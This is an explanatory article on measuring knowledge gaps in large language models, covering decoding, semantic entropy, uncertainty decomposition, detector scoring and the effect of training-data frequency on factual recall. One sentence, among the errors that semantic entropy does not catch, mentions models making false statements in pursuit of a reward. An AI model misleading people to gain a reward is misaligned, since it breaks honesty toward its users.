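# Knowledge gaps in large language models: how to measure missing knowledge behind uncertain answers

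## What does it mean for a model to know too little to answer?

A knowledge gap in a large language model is a question for which the model's trained weights hold too little evidence to support a confident answer. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, in the neural network behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Engineers set them by training the network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Some facts appear in those documents thousands of times and others once or never, but the trained model can write a fluent sentence about any of them. Researchers want to identify which of those sentences have too little evidence behind them.

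### From a question to an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. For the input "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a good model should make "Berlin" by far the likeliest next token, "Bonn" much less likely and "Paris" less likely still. It does so by computing a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

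$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary held only those three tokens, with scores of 6, 2 and 0, the probabilities would be about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. It may pick the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Differences between answers that come only from these random draws are called sampling variability.

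In this scheme, high probability "means typical, not correct" (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). A model can assign 98% probability to a false statement, and a wrong answer that it gives consistently and with high probability is a confident error.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can draw from its weights alone, without documents or tools. The network doesn't contain a list of facts. Training adjusts the weights until "Berlin" becomes probable after an input such as "The capital of Germany is", and in this sense the weights hold the fact. Parametric knowledge depends partly on training-data coverage, meaning how often, and in how many forms, the training text states a fact.

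Closed-book questions test parametric knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) compared the set-up to an exam for which a student must memorise everything beforehand. They trained T5, a Google language model, to answer trivia and search-engine questions without the articles that normally came with them. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent set of 1,000 questions meant to be answered without search. One example is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017-18 season (the answer is 25). An automatic grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the last grade covers abstentions such as "I don't know".

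The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, which model developers can train on. This rules out unpublished facts, but a fact's presence in Wikipedia does not show that a trained model stores it in its weights. Both tests also favour questions that existing models got wrong, so their scores are a poor guide to how common gaps are in everyday use.

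### What counts as a gap

Another question from *SimpleQA Verified* asks where David Hibbett earned his bachelor's degree. If the model's weights don't encode the answer, the model has a knowledge gap, even if his name appeared many times in its training data. Recognising a name, called entity familiarity, is separate from knowing a given fact about the person or thing named.

A wrong answer is weak evidence of a knowledge gap. When Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that automatic grading had marked wrong, only 62% were real errors. For example, when asked who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black*, T5 gave Kate Mulgrew's full name and was marked wrong because it did not match the answer key. Right answers can also be misleading, since a model with no relevant knowledge stored will still be right a third of the time if it picks at random among three options.

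*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this difference by putting each question to a model 100 times, spread over 20 paraphrases, and running statistical tests on the answers. It classes knowledge as "absent" if the answers spread evenly over the options or if most responses are invalid, for example refusals. It classes knowledge as "consistent wrong" if a single wrong option dominates. The method can therefore miss a gap when the model guesses consistently. A model with no information about a certain footballer might guess "Brazil" every time because the player has a Portuguese name, and the test would class that as a firm false belief.

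Some questions are hard to answer correctly for reasons that have little to do with the model's weights. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from psychology, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The right response is to correct the false premise. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has a different answer in different countries. This is input ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that comes from how the question is worded. And nobody can say how many hairs Cleopatra had on her head the day she died, so more training text would not help a model answer that question.

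Events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, are a borderline case. A model whose training text ends in June 2026 cannot contain the result of an election that November, so we can tell from the date alone that the knowledge is missing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) accordingly tests outdated knowledge and factual gaps with separate sets of questions. It is harder to tell whether a model has learned a fact that was public before the cutoff, because that fact may or may not have left a usable trace.

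Researchers use the term "knowledge gap" in at least two senses. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, a method based on the gradients used in training, try to determine whether a model "possesses sufficient latent knowledge" for a question. In practice, they equate a gap with the difference between correct and incorrect answers, and they label a question answerable when enough of the model's sampled answers are right. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, define the boundary by the questions a model can "confidently answer". *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a stricter rule, placing a fact outside the boundary only if no wording of the question raises the probability of the right answer above a threshold.

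The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) organizes these usages into three nested boundaries. The outward boundary encloses what a model gets right under every wording that someone has tried. The parametric boundary encloses what the model would get right under at least one possible wording, and the universal boundary encloses everything humans know. The survey finds that most detection methods target the outward boundary, which is understandable because nobody can try every possible wording.

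Kim and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot verify whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge, so they test its behaviour instead. They ask each question in 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings, and count the knowledge as accessible if any attempt succeeds. Further attempts can only move questions from inaccessible to accessible, so they treat the inaccessible share as an upper bound. It is not a strict upper bound on missing knowledge, because a lucky guess also counts as access. Among the questions that became accessible through repeated attempts, a Gemma model answered the median question correctly in only 17% of paraphrases, and a Llama model in 13%.

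Even this crude check is rare. In an audit of 91 conference papers on hallucination, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and 11% of the 91 did so without testing whether a new phrasing, instruction or sampling setting would fix the error.

From here on, "knowledge gap" means too little evidence in the weights, as in the opening definition, regardless of what the answer looks like. This includes encoding failures, where training never stored the fact in usable form, but not recall failures, where the fact is stored but the model does not produce it when asked. The title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) refers to these two failures.

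### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statistics has an older, similar distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the world or in the question, so learning does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the learner has not learned, and more data can reduce it.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard formula. It starts from a set of models that all fit the training data, weighted by how plausible each one is, and it uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is (zero for a certainty, one bit for a fair coin):

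$$\text{entropy of the average prediction} = \text{average entropy of each model} + \text{disagreement}$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second, called mutual information, is the epistemic part. Suppose two equally plausible models answer a yes-or-no question. If both assign 50% to "yes", the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns 100% to "yes" and the other 100% to "no", the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. Many detection methods estimate something like the second term from ensemble disagreement, which is how much several models, or several versions of one model, differ on the same question.

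A deployed language model is a single set of weights. The epistemic term measures disagreement between models, so with only one model it is zero by construction. The formula then counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, "even when it reflects missing knowledge", as Lin and colleagues observe.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues a case and reports no new experiment, hold that the trouble goes deeper. Definitions of the two words contradict each other. In the example of the two certain models, anyone who equates epistemic uncertainty with disagreement must call it maximal. Anyone who counts the models still in play must call it nearly minimal, since training has ruled out all but two. A third school looks at how much training data lay close to the question, and on that view the example cannot be settled without knowing the data. (This third definition comes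 closest to a knowledge gap.)

Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the model. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves an error that more data can't remove but a more flexible model can. In practice, estimates of reducible and irreducible uncertainty are also hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues cite work by Mucsányi and others that found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates across many methods.

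Conversation makes the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty even less clear. The uncertainty about the Harry Potter release date seems irreducible, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means, provided the user can answer.

These objections seem to apply only partly to missing knowledge. The correlations that Kirchhof and colleagues plot come from an ensemble of image classifiers, and they are stronger evidence against the estimators than against the concept. The argument from conversation is stronger, but it is about which doubts somebody could remove, and when. The label we give the uncertainty doesn't change whether training left Radović's tally of games in the model's weights. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves separate lack of knowledge from underspecified questions because the two need different treatment. They also grant that the old terms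 remain useful, for instance in choosing which data to train on next, if authors define them.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose to widen the word instead. They call epistemic any uncertainty that some experiment can reduce, whether or not the experiment touches the weights. For a question $X$, an answer $Y$ and some added context $C$, the reducible part is

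$$H[P(Y \mid X)] - \mathbb{E}_{C}\, H[P(Y \mid X, C)],$$

the average fall in the entropy $H$ of the answer once the context is there. The context might be a clarification, a set of worked examples or a retrieved document. Even a coin toss becomes epistemic for someone who can measure the physical state of the coin.

This proposal therefore counts ambiguity as epistemic uncertainty, so the category covers more than missing knowledge. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to see which added information settles the answer. The question was ambiguous if naming the country is enough, but the weights probably lacked the fact if only a document works. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a measure by Du and others of how much supplied text changes a model's answers about a given entity, and they interpret the largest effects as a sign of "shaky knowledge" in the weights. That inference is open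 to doubt, because a model trained to follow the documents it receives may change its answer even when its weights contain the fact. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that the experimenter has to guess the possible sources of uncertainty in advance.

Other papers list where uncertainty enters. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the input, the reasoning, the parameters and the prediction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process that picks tokens. Missing knowledge belongs with the parameters in both schemes, but Liu and colleagues also include wrongly learned facts there.

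### Scoring a detector

A detector is any method that scores how likely a question or answer is to involve a knowledge gap. Some detectors compare sampled answers. One such measure is semantic entropy, which is calculated by grouping answers with the same meaning and taking the entropy over the groups. Other detectors are probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes text).

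The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random failure above a random success. Suppose a detector rates six questions between 0 and 1. The model then gets three wrong, which scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three right, which scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each failure with each success gives nine pairs. The failure has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

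Calibration is a different property. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the model's failure rates, so that the model fails on 70% of the questions scored 0.7. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error, sorting the scores into bins and averaging the difference between score and failure rate. Dividing all six scores by ten would not change their order or the AUROC, but the average predicted risk of failure would then be 5% when half the answers are wrong. A detector that scored every question 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.5. Wang and colleagues report AUROC rather than calibration in their main results because they want to locate the boundary of a model's knowledge, not to attach a probability to each answer.

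A score can have a high AUROC because it tracks something incidental, such as answer length. Lin and colleagues warn that an answer's total probability falls as it gets longer, so where longer answers are also wrong more often, a score that mostly tracks length will look predictive.

The AUROC also depends on what counts as a failure, and most studies count wrong answers. Suppose that in the example above, the wrong answer scored 0.7 came from failing to recall a fact stored in the weights, and the right answer scored 0.3 was a lucky guess. The answers where knowledge is missing then have scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and the others have scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The answer with missing knowledge has the higher score in only five of the nine pairs, so the same detector has an AUROC of 0.56 for missing knowledge, compared with 0.89 for wrong answers.

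## How does missing knowledge differ from randomness in sampling?

Because a model samples its answers, it can answer the same question in two different ways even though its weights have not changed. Two differing answers alone don't show whether the weights contain too little information about the fact or whether sampling happened to produce something other than the model's usual answer.

### Decoding

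The simplest decoding method, greedy search, takes the most likely token at every position, so it returns the same answer every time. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that greedy search can miss the most likely sentence, because the most likely token at one step may lead to a less likely sentence overall. Beam search, which also involves no random draws, reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial sentences and choosing the most probable one at the end.

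Other methods draw tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software divides every score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before it applies the softmax formula:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and at very high temperatures all tokens become equally likely (*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, 2025).

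Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and only three one-token answers are possible, with scores of 2 for Canberra, 1 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The last column gives the entropy in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. (One nat is about 1.44 bits, and three equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.10 nats.)

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Entropy |
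|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 1.02 |

The model is wrong about one time in eight at the lowest temperature and about half the time at the highest, although its weights and scores are the same in every row. Temperature never changes the ranking of the answers. If training had given Sydney the highest score, greedy search would return Sydney every time, and a lower temperature would make the wrong answer more frequent.

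Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and draws from those. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At a temperature of 1, both $k=2$ and $p=0.9$ would remove Melbourne, since Canberra and Sydney together have 91% of the probability. The software would then rescale their probabilities to 73% and 27%.

Even when decoding always returns the same answer, token probabilities may still indicate uncertainty. OpenAI's programming interface, for example, typically reports these probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever sampling temperature the user chose. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) used token probabilities to rank answers from several deterministic decoding methods, and scored the rankings on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking by answer quality. With greedy search on TriviaQA, a large set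 of trivia questions, ranking by the probability of the whole answer scored 63 for one Llama 2 model and 65 for Zephyr, but only 21 for a version of Llama 3.

### Semantic entropy

Sampling several answers and measuring how much their wording differs can overstate a model's uncertainty, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" all mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed measuring the spread of meanings instead. The method became widely known through *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*.

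The method samples several answers to a question $x$ and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which a second language model judges. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and takes the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Suppose five answers to the question about Australia are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". They form groups of three, one and one. If all five answers count equally, the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

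$$SE = -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95 \text{ nats}.$$

Counting the five strings separately would give an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. If all five answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues call the version that weights answers equally the discrete version, and it needs only the text of the answers. Their main version weights each answer by its token probabilities, adjusted for length, and performs about as well.

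They tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five sets of questions, withholding the passages that normally accompany some of the questions. For each question they drew ten answers at a temperature of 1. They also drew one at 0.1 as the model's best attempt and marked it right or wrong. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning.

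The paper targets errors called confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. This category excludes systematic failures of reasoning, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a misconception. Farquhar said in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

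Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. Their experiments don't test this, since they score the method only on how well it detects wrong answers, and they say they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. One of their examples suggests a mixture of the two. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The model probably has some knowledge of the drug, since it would be unlikely to name KRAS otherwise.

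The score also depends on how the answers are grouped. When asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. The number of samples also affects the score. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, the research group behind the method, recommends "5 or so". With five samples, the discrete version cannot exceed 1.61 nats, however many different answers the model might give. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the average estimate for GPT-4o on 175 programming problems rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty. Short factual questions have fewer plausible answers than programming problems, so using only five samples probably underestimates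 their scores by less.

### Varying one source at a time

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) use semantic entropy to look for the cause of uncertainty. They name three sources: input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. For each source, they vary one part of the process, collect five answers and compute their probability-weighted semantic entropy.

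| Source | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguity | Five paraphrases of the question, written by GPT-5-nano | The weights; greedy decoding |
| Knowledge gaps | Five fine-tuned versions of the model | The question; greedy decoding |
| Decoding randomness | Five random seeds, at a temperature of 0.7 in the main results | The question; the weights |

The questions came from TriviaQA and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The models were Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion. The knowledge test covered only Llama 3 and the largest Gemma, and its scores predicted TriviaQA errors no better than chance.

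Two TriviaQA questions illustrate the difference between missing knowledge and randomness in sampling. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, the largest Gemma consistently answered "The Gangster", while the answer key has "The Kentuckian". Because the answer did not vary, random sampling does not explain the mismatch. The authors suggest that the weights may hold too little about Matthau's early career, or that "first movie" may be ambiguous between a first credited role and an earliest appearance. Asked who voiced Gomez in the Hanna-Barbera cartoons based on *The Addams Family*, the same model always gave the correct answer, John Astin, under greedy decoding, but sometimes said Ted Cassidy with temperature sampling.

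On TriviaQA, the decoding score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.731 for Llama 3 and 0.636 for the largest Gemma. The paraphrase score reached 0.705 for Llama 3 and 0.761 for Gemma. Taparia and colleagues infer that failures in bigger models come more from sensitivity to phrasing than from sampling noise, but two models from different families are weak evidence for this. Across the Gemma sizes they found no steady trend, although the decoding score did better at 1 billion parameters and the paraphrase score did better at 12 and 27 billion. On the mathematics problems, both scores were near chance for Llama 3 (0.533 for decoding and 0.518 for paraphrases) and well below chance for Gemma (0.383 and 0.334), so Gemma's wrong answers tended to vary less than its right ones.

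The "input ambiguity" test can also give a high score to a question that isn't ambiguous. One example asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The answers to its paraphrases disagreed enough to give a score of 0.72, yet neither the question nor any paraphrase leaves doubt about which musical is meant. A fact stored weakly in the model's weights would explain this disagreement better. If the model finds two answers almost equally likely, a small change of wording can reverse their order, and random draws from the original wording will alternate between them. The weakly stored fact then raises both the ambiguity score and the score for randomness in sampling.

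Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the sources of uncertainty interact. For example, an ambiguous question spreads probability over several readings, which increases the variation between random draws. They therefore call their three scores a diagnostic tool and warn against adding them up. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, acknowledge a similar problem with an earlier scheme with four sources. They have a model paraphrase a question, clarify it, answer it and then check its own answer, and they repeat this chain several times. They treat variation among the checked answers, measured by entropy, as a sign of limited knowledge or reasoning, and the change between first and checked answers as a sign of errors in generation. Taparia and colleagues would instead attribute variation between repeated answers to decoding.

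Taparia and colleagues compared decoding methods and found that top-k, top-p and temperature sampling all gave much better predictions of failure than greedy or beam search, for every model. They conclude that deterministic decoding can hide uncertainty. The result is partly due to the design, because five greedy runs on one question give identical answers, so the entropy is zero for every question. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this problem by using the token probabilities from a single greedy answer.

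Taparia and colleagues also sorted the TriviaQA questions into nine groups by whether their scores for paraphrasing and decoding were low, moderate or high. The model failed on 17% of questions where both scores were low and 83% where both were high. Variation is therefore a useful warning, but some of the most stable answers were still wrong.

It is unclear which answers were counted as wrong in these figures, because the paper gives two different rules for judging them. The main text accepts an answer if its Rouge-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, is at least 0.3. The appendix instead requires that the answer and the reference entail each other. In the paper's own example, "The Gangster" and "The Kentuckian" share one of two words, which gives a Rouge-L score of 0.5 unless the software drops articles first. Gemma's wrong answer about Matthau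 would then count as correct under the main text's rule.

### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. For four models on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC above 0.90 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.44 to 0.52 for self-consistent errors. The low figures are nearly inevitable, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and the definition selects errors without any. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied were much rarer in larger models, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with size. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models'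 errors.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for newer models, based on tests of GPT-5.4 and three others on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions with wrong answers had sampled answers that all fell into one group. On finance and law questions given to GPT-5.4 without documents, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.507, barely better than guessing.

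The 99% comes from a set of financial summaries and probably overstates the problem. On those questions, a measure that scores how similar the answers are, instead of sorting them into groups, raised GPT-5.4's AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750. The answers evidently differed in ways that the grouping ignored. Token probabilities also recovered some of the lost signal, but 21% to 56% of the wrong answers in a single group, depending on the dataset, looked more certain by this measure than the typical right answer. Pawar and colleagues also gave the models source documents in several of the datasets, and errors there may not involve missing parametric knowledge.

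Training after the main text-prediction stage can also reduce variation in sampled answers. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the version trained to follow instructions. Ten sampled answers fell into a single group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the instruction-trained one. In a separate comparison of training stages, most of the loss of variation came from preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people rate highly. The base model is unlikely to have lacked so many more of the facts, so the change in spread mostly reflects how the models answer. The size of the effect depends on the model family and on how Liu grouped the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 40% of questions produced a single group when Liu grouped answers by overlapping word pairs, and 79% did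 when Liu used a language model's numerical representations of the answers.

Raising the temperature helps only a little. In Liu's tests on TruthfulQA, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. More varied answers also do not necessarily improve detection. For a small Llama model on TriviaQA, *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.83 for semantic entropy at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.

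Agreement among samples does not prove that an answer is correct, even when many samples are drawn. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied batches of answers in which the most common answer was wrong. They used other batches to estimate which wrong answers the model tended to give on each question, then simulated independent draws with those tendencies. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. Most of the agreement is therefore what repeated draws would produce when one wrong answer is more likely than the others. Drawing more samples estimates the same distribution more precisely but does not change which answer is most likely.

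### Knowledge and stability

Whether a model's weights hold a fact is a separate question from whether its answers vary. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies wrong answers by both knowledge and certainty. It counts knowledge as absent if one greedy answer and five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 are all wrong, which happened on about 30% of TriviaQA questions for each of three models. All six answers were right on about 66% of questions, and fewer than 4% fell in between. The table below uses a similar classification but also includes right answers, with examples from Farquhar and colleagues (fado and STARD10, both for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2) and from Taparia and colleagues (Gomez and Matthau, for Gemma 3).

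| | Answers stable | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge present** | Which European country has fado as its national music? Always Portugal, which is right. | Who voiced Gomez? John Astin under greedy decoding, sometimes Ted Cassidy under sampling. |
| **Knowledge missing** | What was Walter Matthau's first film? Always "The Gangster", which is wrong. | What does the protein STARD10 do? A different function in each sample. |

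Nobody has checked the weights for any of these facts, so assigning the examples to rows is a matter of judgement. Astin also played Gomez in the 1960s live-action television series, and a model could name him by association without having stored anything about the cartoon. One of the sampled answers about STARD10 mentioned lipid metabolism, which is close, since STARD10 transfers lipids. The Matthau answer might be a false belief learned from the training text, or a confident error about a fact that the weights do store.

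Randomness in sampling depends on the decoding method, whereas missing knowledge does not. Sampling can still expose a knowledge gap, because a model with little evidence about a fact may spread its probability over several answers, which then appear across repeated samples. Ou and colleagues describe a one-way dependence in which uncertainty in the parameters affects the token probabilities, which in turn affect decoding. A high score for decoding uncertainty may therefore come from missing knowledge, but the score alone doesn't show whether it does.

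The difference affects which remedy works. Taparia and colleagues suggest adjusting the sampling strategy when decoding uncertainty is high. Switching to greedy search would work for Gomez, where the model's most likely answer is correct. For STARD10, it would remove the variation but not the knowledge gap, so a user would see the same, probably false, function for the protein every time.

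## How do training data and model size decide which facts a model holds?

Far more web pages say that Dante was born in Florence than say what the protein STARD10 does, so a model trained on web text has many more chances to learn the first fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy on trivia questions rises with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

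### Counting documents

Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often a fact appears in training text by counting the documents that mention both an entity from a question and an entity from its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The 2.1 terabytes of text were too much to read, so they found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database. They discarded questions with a count of zero because a linking error was the most likely explanation. This also removed questions about any facts that were actually missing from the text, which would be the clearest knowledge gaps.

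The number of documents that mention only one of the two entities predicts accuracy less well. Accuracy also rises with this number overall, but not among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. This fits the distinction between being familiar with an entity and knowing a particular fact about it.

Questions about obscure subjects might also be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their scores suggest that the obscure questions are easy to understand without showing how hard they are to answer from memory.

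Retraining gave better evidence of causation. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document that mentioned both entities for any of these questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. They trained a second model on what remained. It did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents. On questions with few documents, both models did poorly and the difference was small.

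The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, and looking only at the affected questions does not correct for this. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain a large drop in accuracy, so the experiment supports a causal effect for well-covered facts. It provides little evidence about rare facts, because the first model seldom answered those correctly and its accuracy on them could not fall much.

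Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models or larger training collections would close the gap. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and extending that line implied that competitive accuracy would need about a quadrillion parameters. This forecast is weak because it extrapolates to more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model and assumes that the training text stays the same while the model grows. As for larger collections, BLOOM gained about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in documents, or 10 points per tenfold increase, so five times as much text would add about 7 points.

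### Smaller units and known training text

Later studies count sentences or short passages instead of whole documents. Some also train their own models, so the researchers have a complete record of the training data.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters, two for each of four network designs, on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted a sentence as an occurrence of a fact if it named both of the fact's entities, including by an alias. To test a fact, they gave each model a set of statements that differed only in the answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and checked whether the model gave the true one the highest probability. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 33% for facts with fewer than 1,024 occurrences and from 79% to 89% for the rest.

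They also fitted a curve for the chance of a correct answer after $x$ occurrences:

$$P(\text{correct}) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A higher $\alpha$ means a model gains more from each occurrence. The best model, a Llama design with 360 million parameters, had an $\alpha$ of 0.120. For this model, the curve gives an accuracy of 12% on facts with no occurrences, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The 12% at zero may come from educated guesses or sentences that the matching program missed. The curve underestimates accuracy on common facts. It gives only 78% at 100,000 occurrences, but the model's measured accuracy on facts with at least 1,024 occurrences was 85%.

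Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models with 170 million to one billion parameters on English Wikipedia, for one, two, four or six passes over its 3.6 billion tokens. They marked every entity in the text using Wikipedia's hyperlinks, an entity linker and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. A passage about the Buffalo Bills therefore counts as mentioning the football team even if it never gives the team's name.

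The models were tested on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one alone, and better than Wikipedia page views, a common measure of popularity. The models reached 66% accuracy when the subject and answer often occur together, but only 7.4% overall, because most of PopQA covers rare facts.

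Gottesman and colleagues also tested saved versions of a one-billion-parameter model, spaced 20,000 training steps apart. The model learned 8% of the facts with 1 to 10 shared passages, the rarest group, and forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000, the most frequent group. Many shared passages therefore don't guarantee that the finished model still holds a fact, even if an earlier version could answer the question.

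The two studies found different effects of model size. In Christoph and colleagues' tests, the larger model of each design did 2 to 4 points better on the less frequent facts, but two of the four did slightly worse than their smaller counterparts on the frequent ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that size helped with facts in 100 or more shared passages and hardly at all with rarer ones. The test format may explain much of this difference. Ranking ready-made statements can detect a slight preference for the truth, whereas PopQA requires the model to produce the answer, which models this small rarely manage for rare facts. If every model scores close to zero, the test cannot reveal an effect of size. Kandpal and colleagues tested much larger models and did find that accuracy on rare facts rose with size.

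### Why a count is only a proxy

A document can mention both entities without stating the fact. To answer one TriviaQA question, a model must name the New York building by William Van Alen that was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. A page may name the architect and the Chrysler Building but omit the record. When Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer, 27% something relevant and 40% nothing useful.

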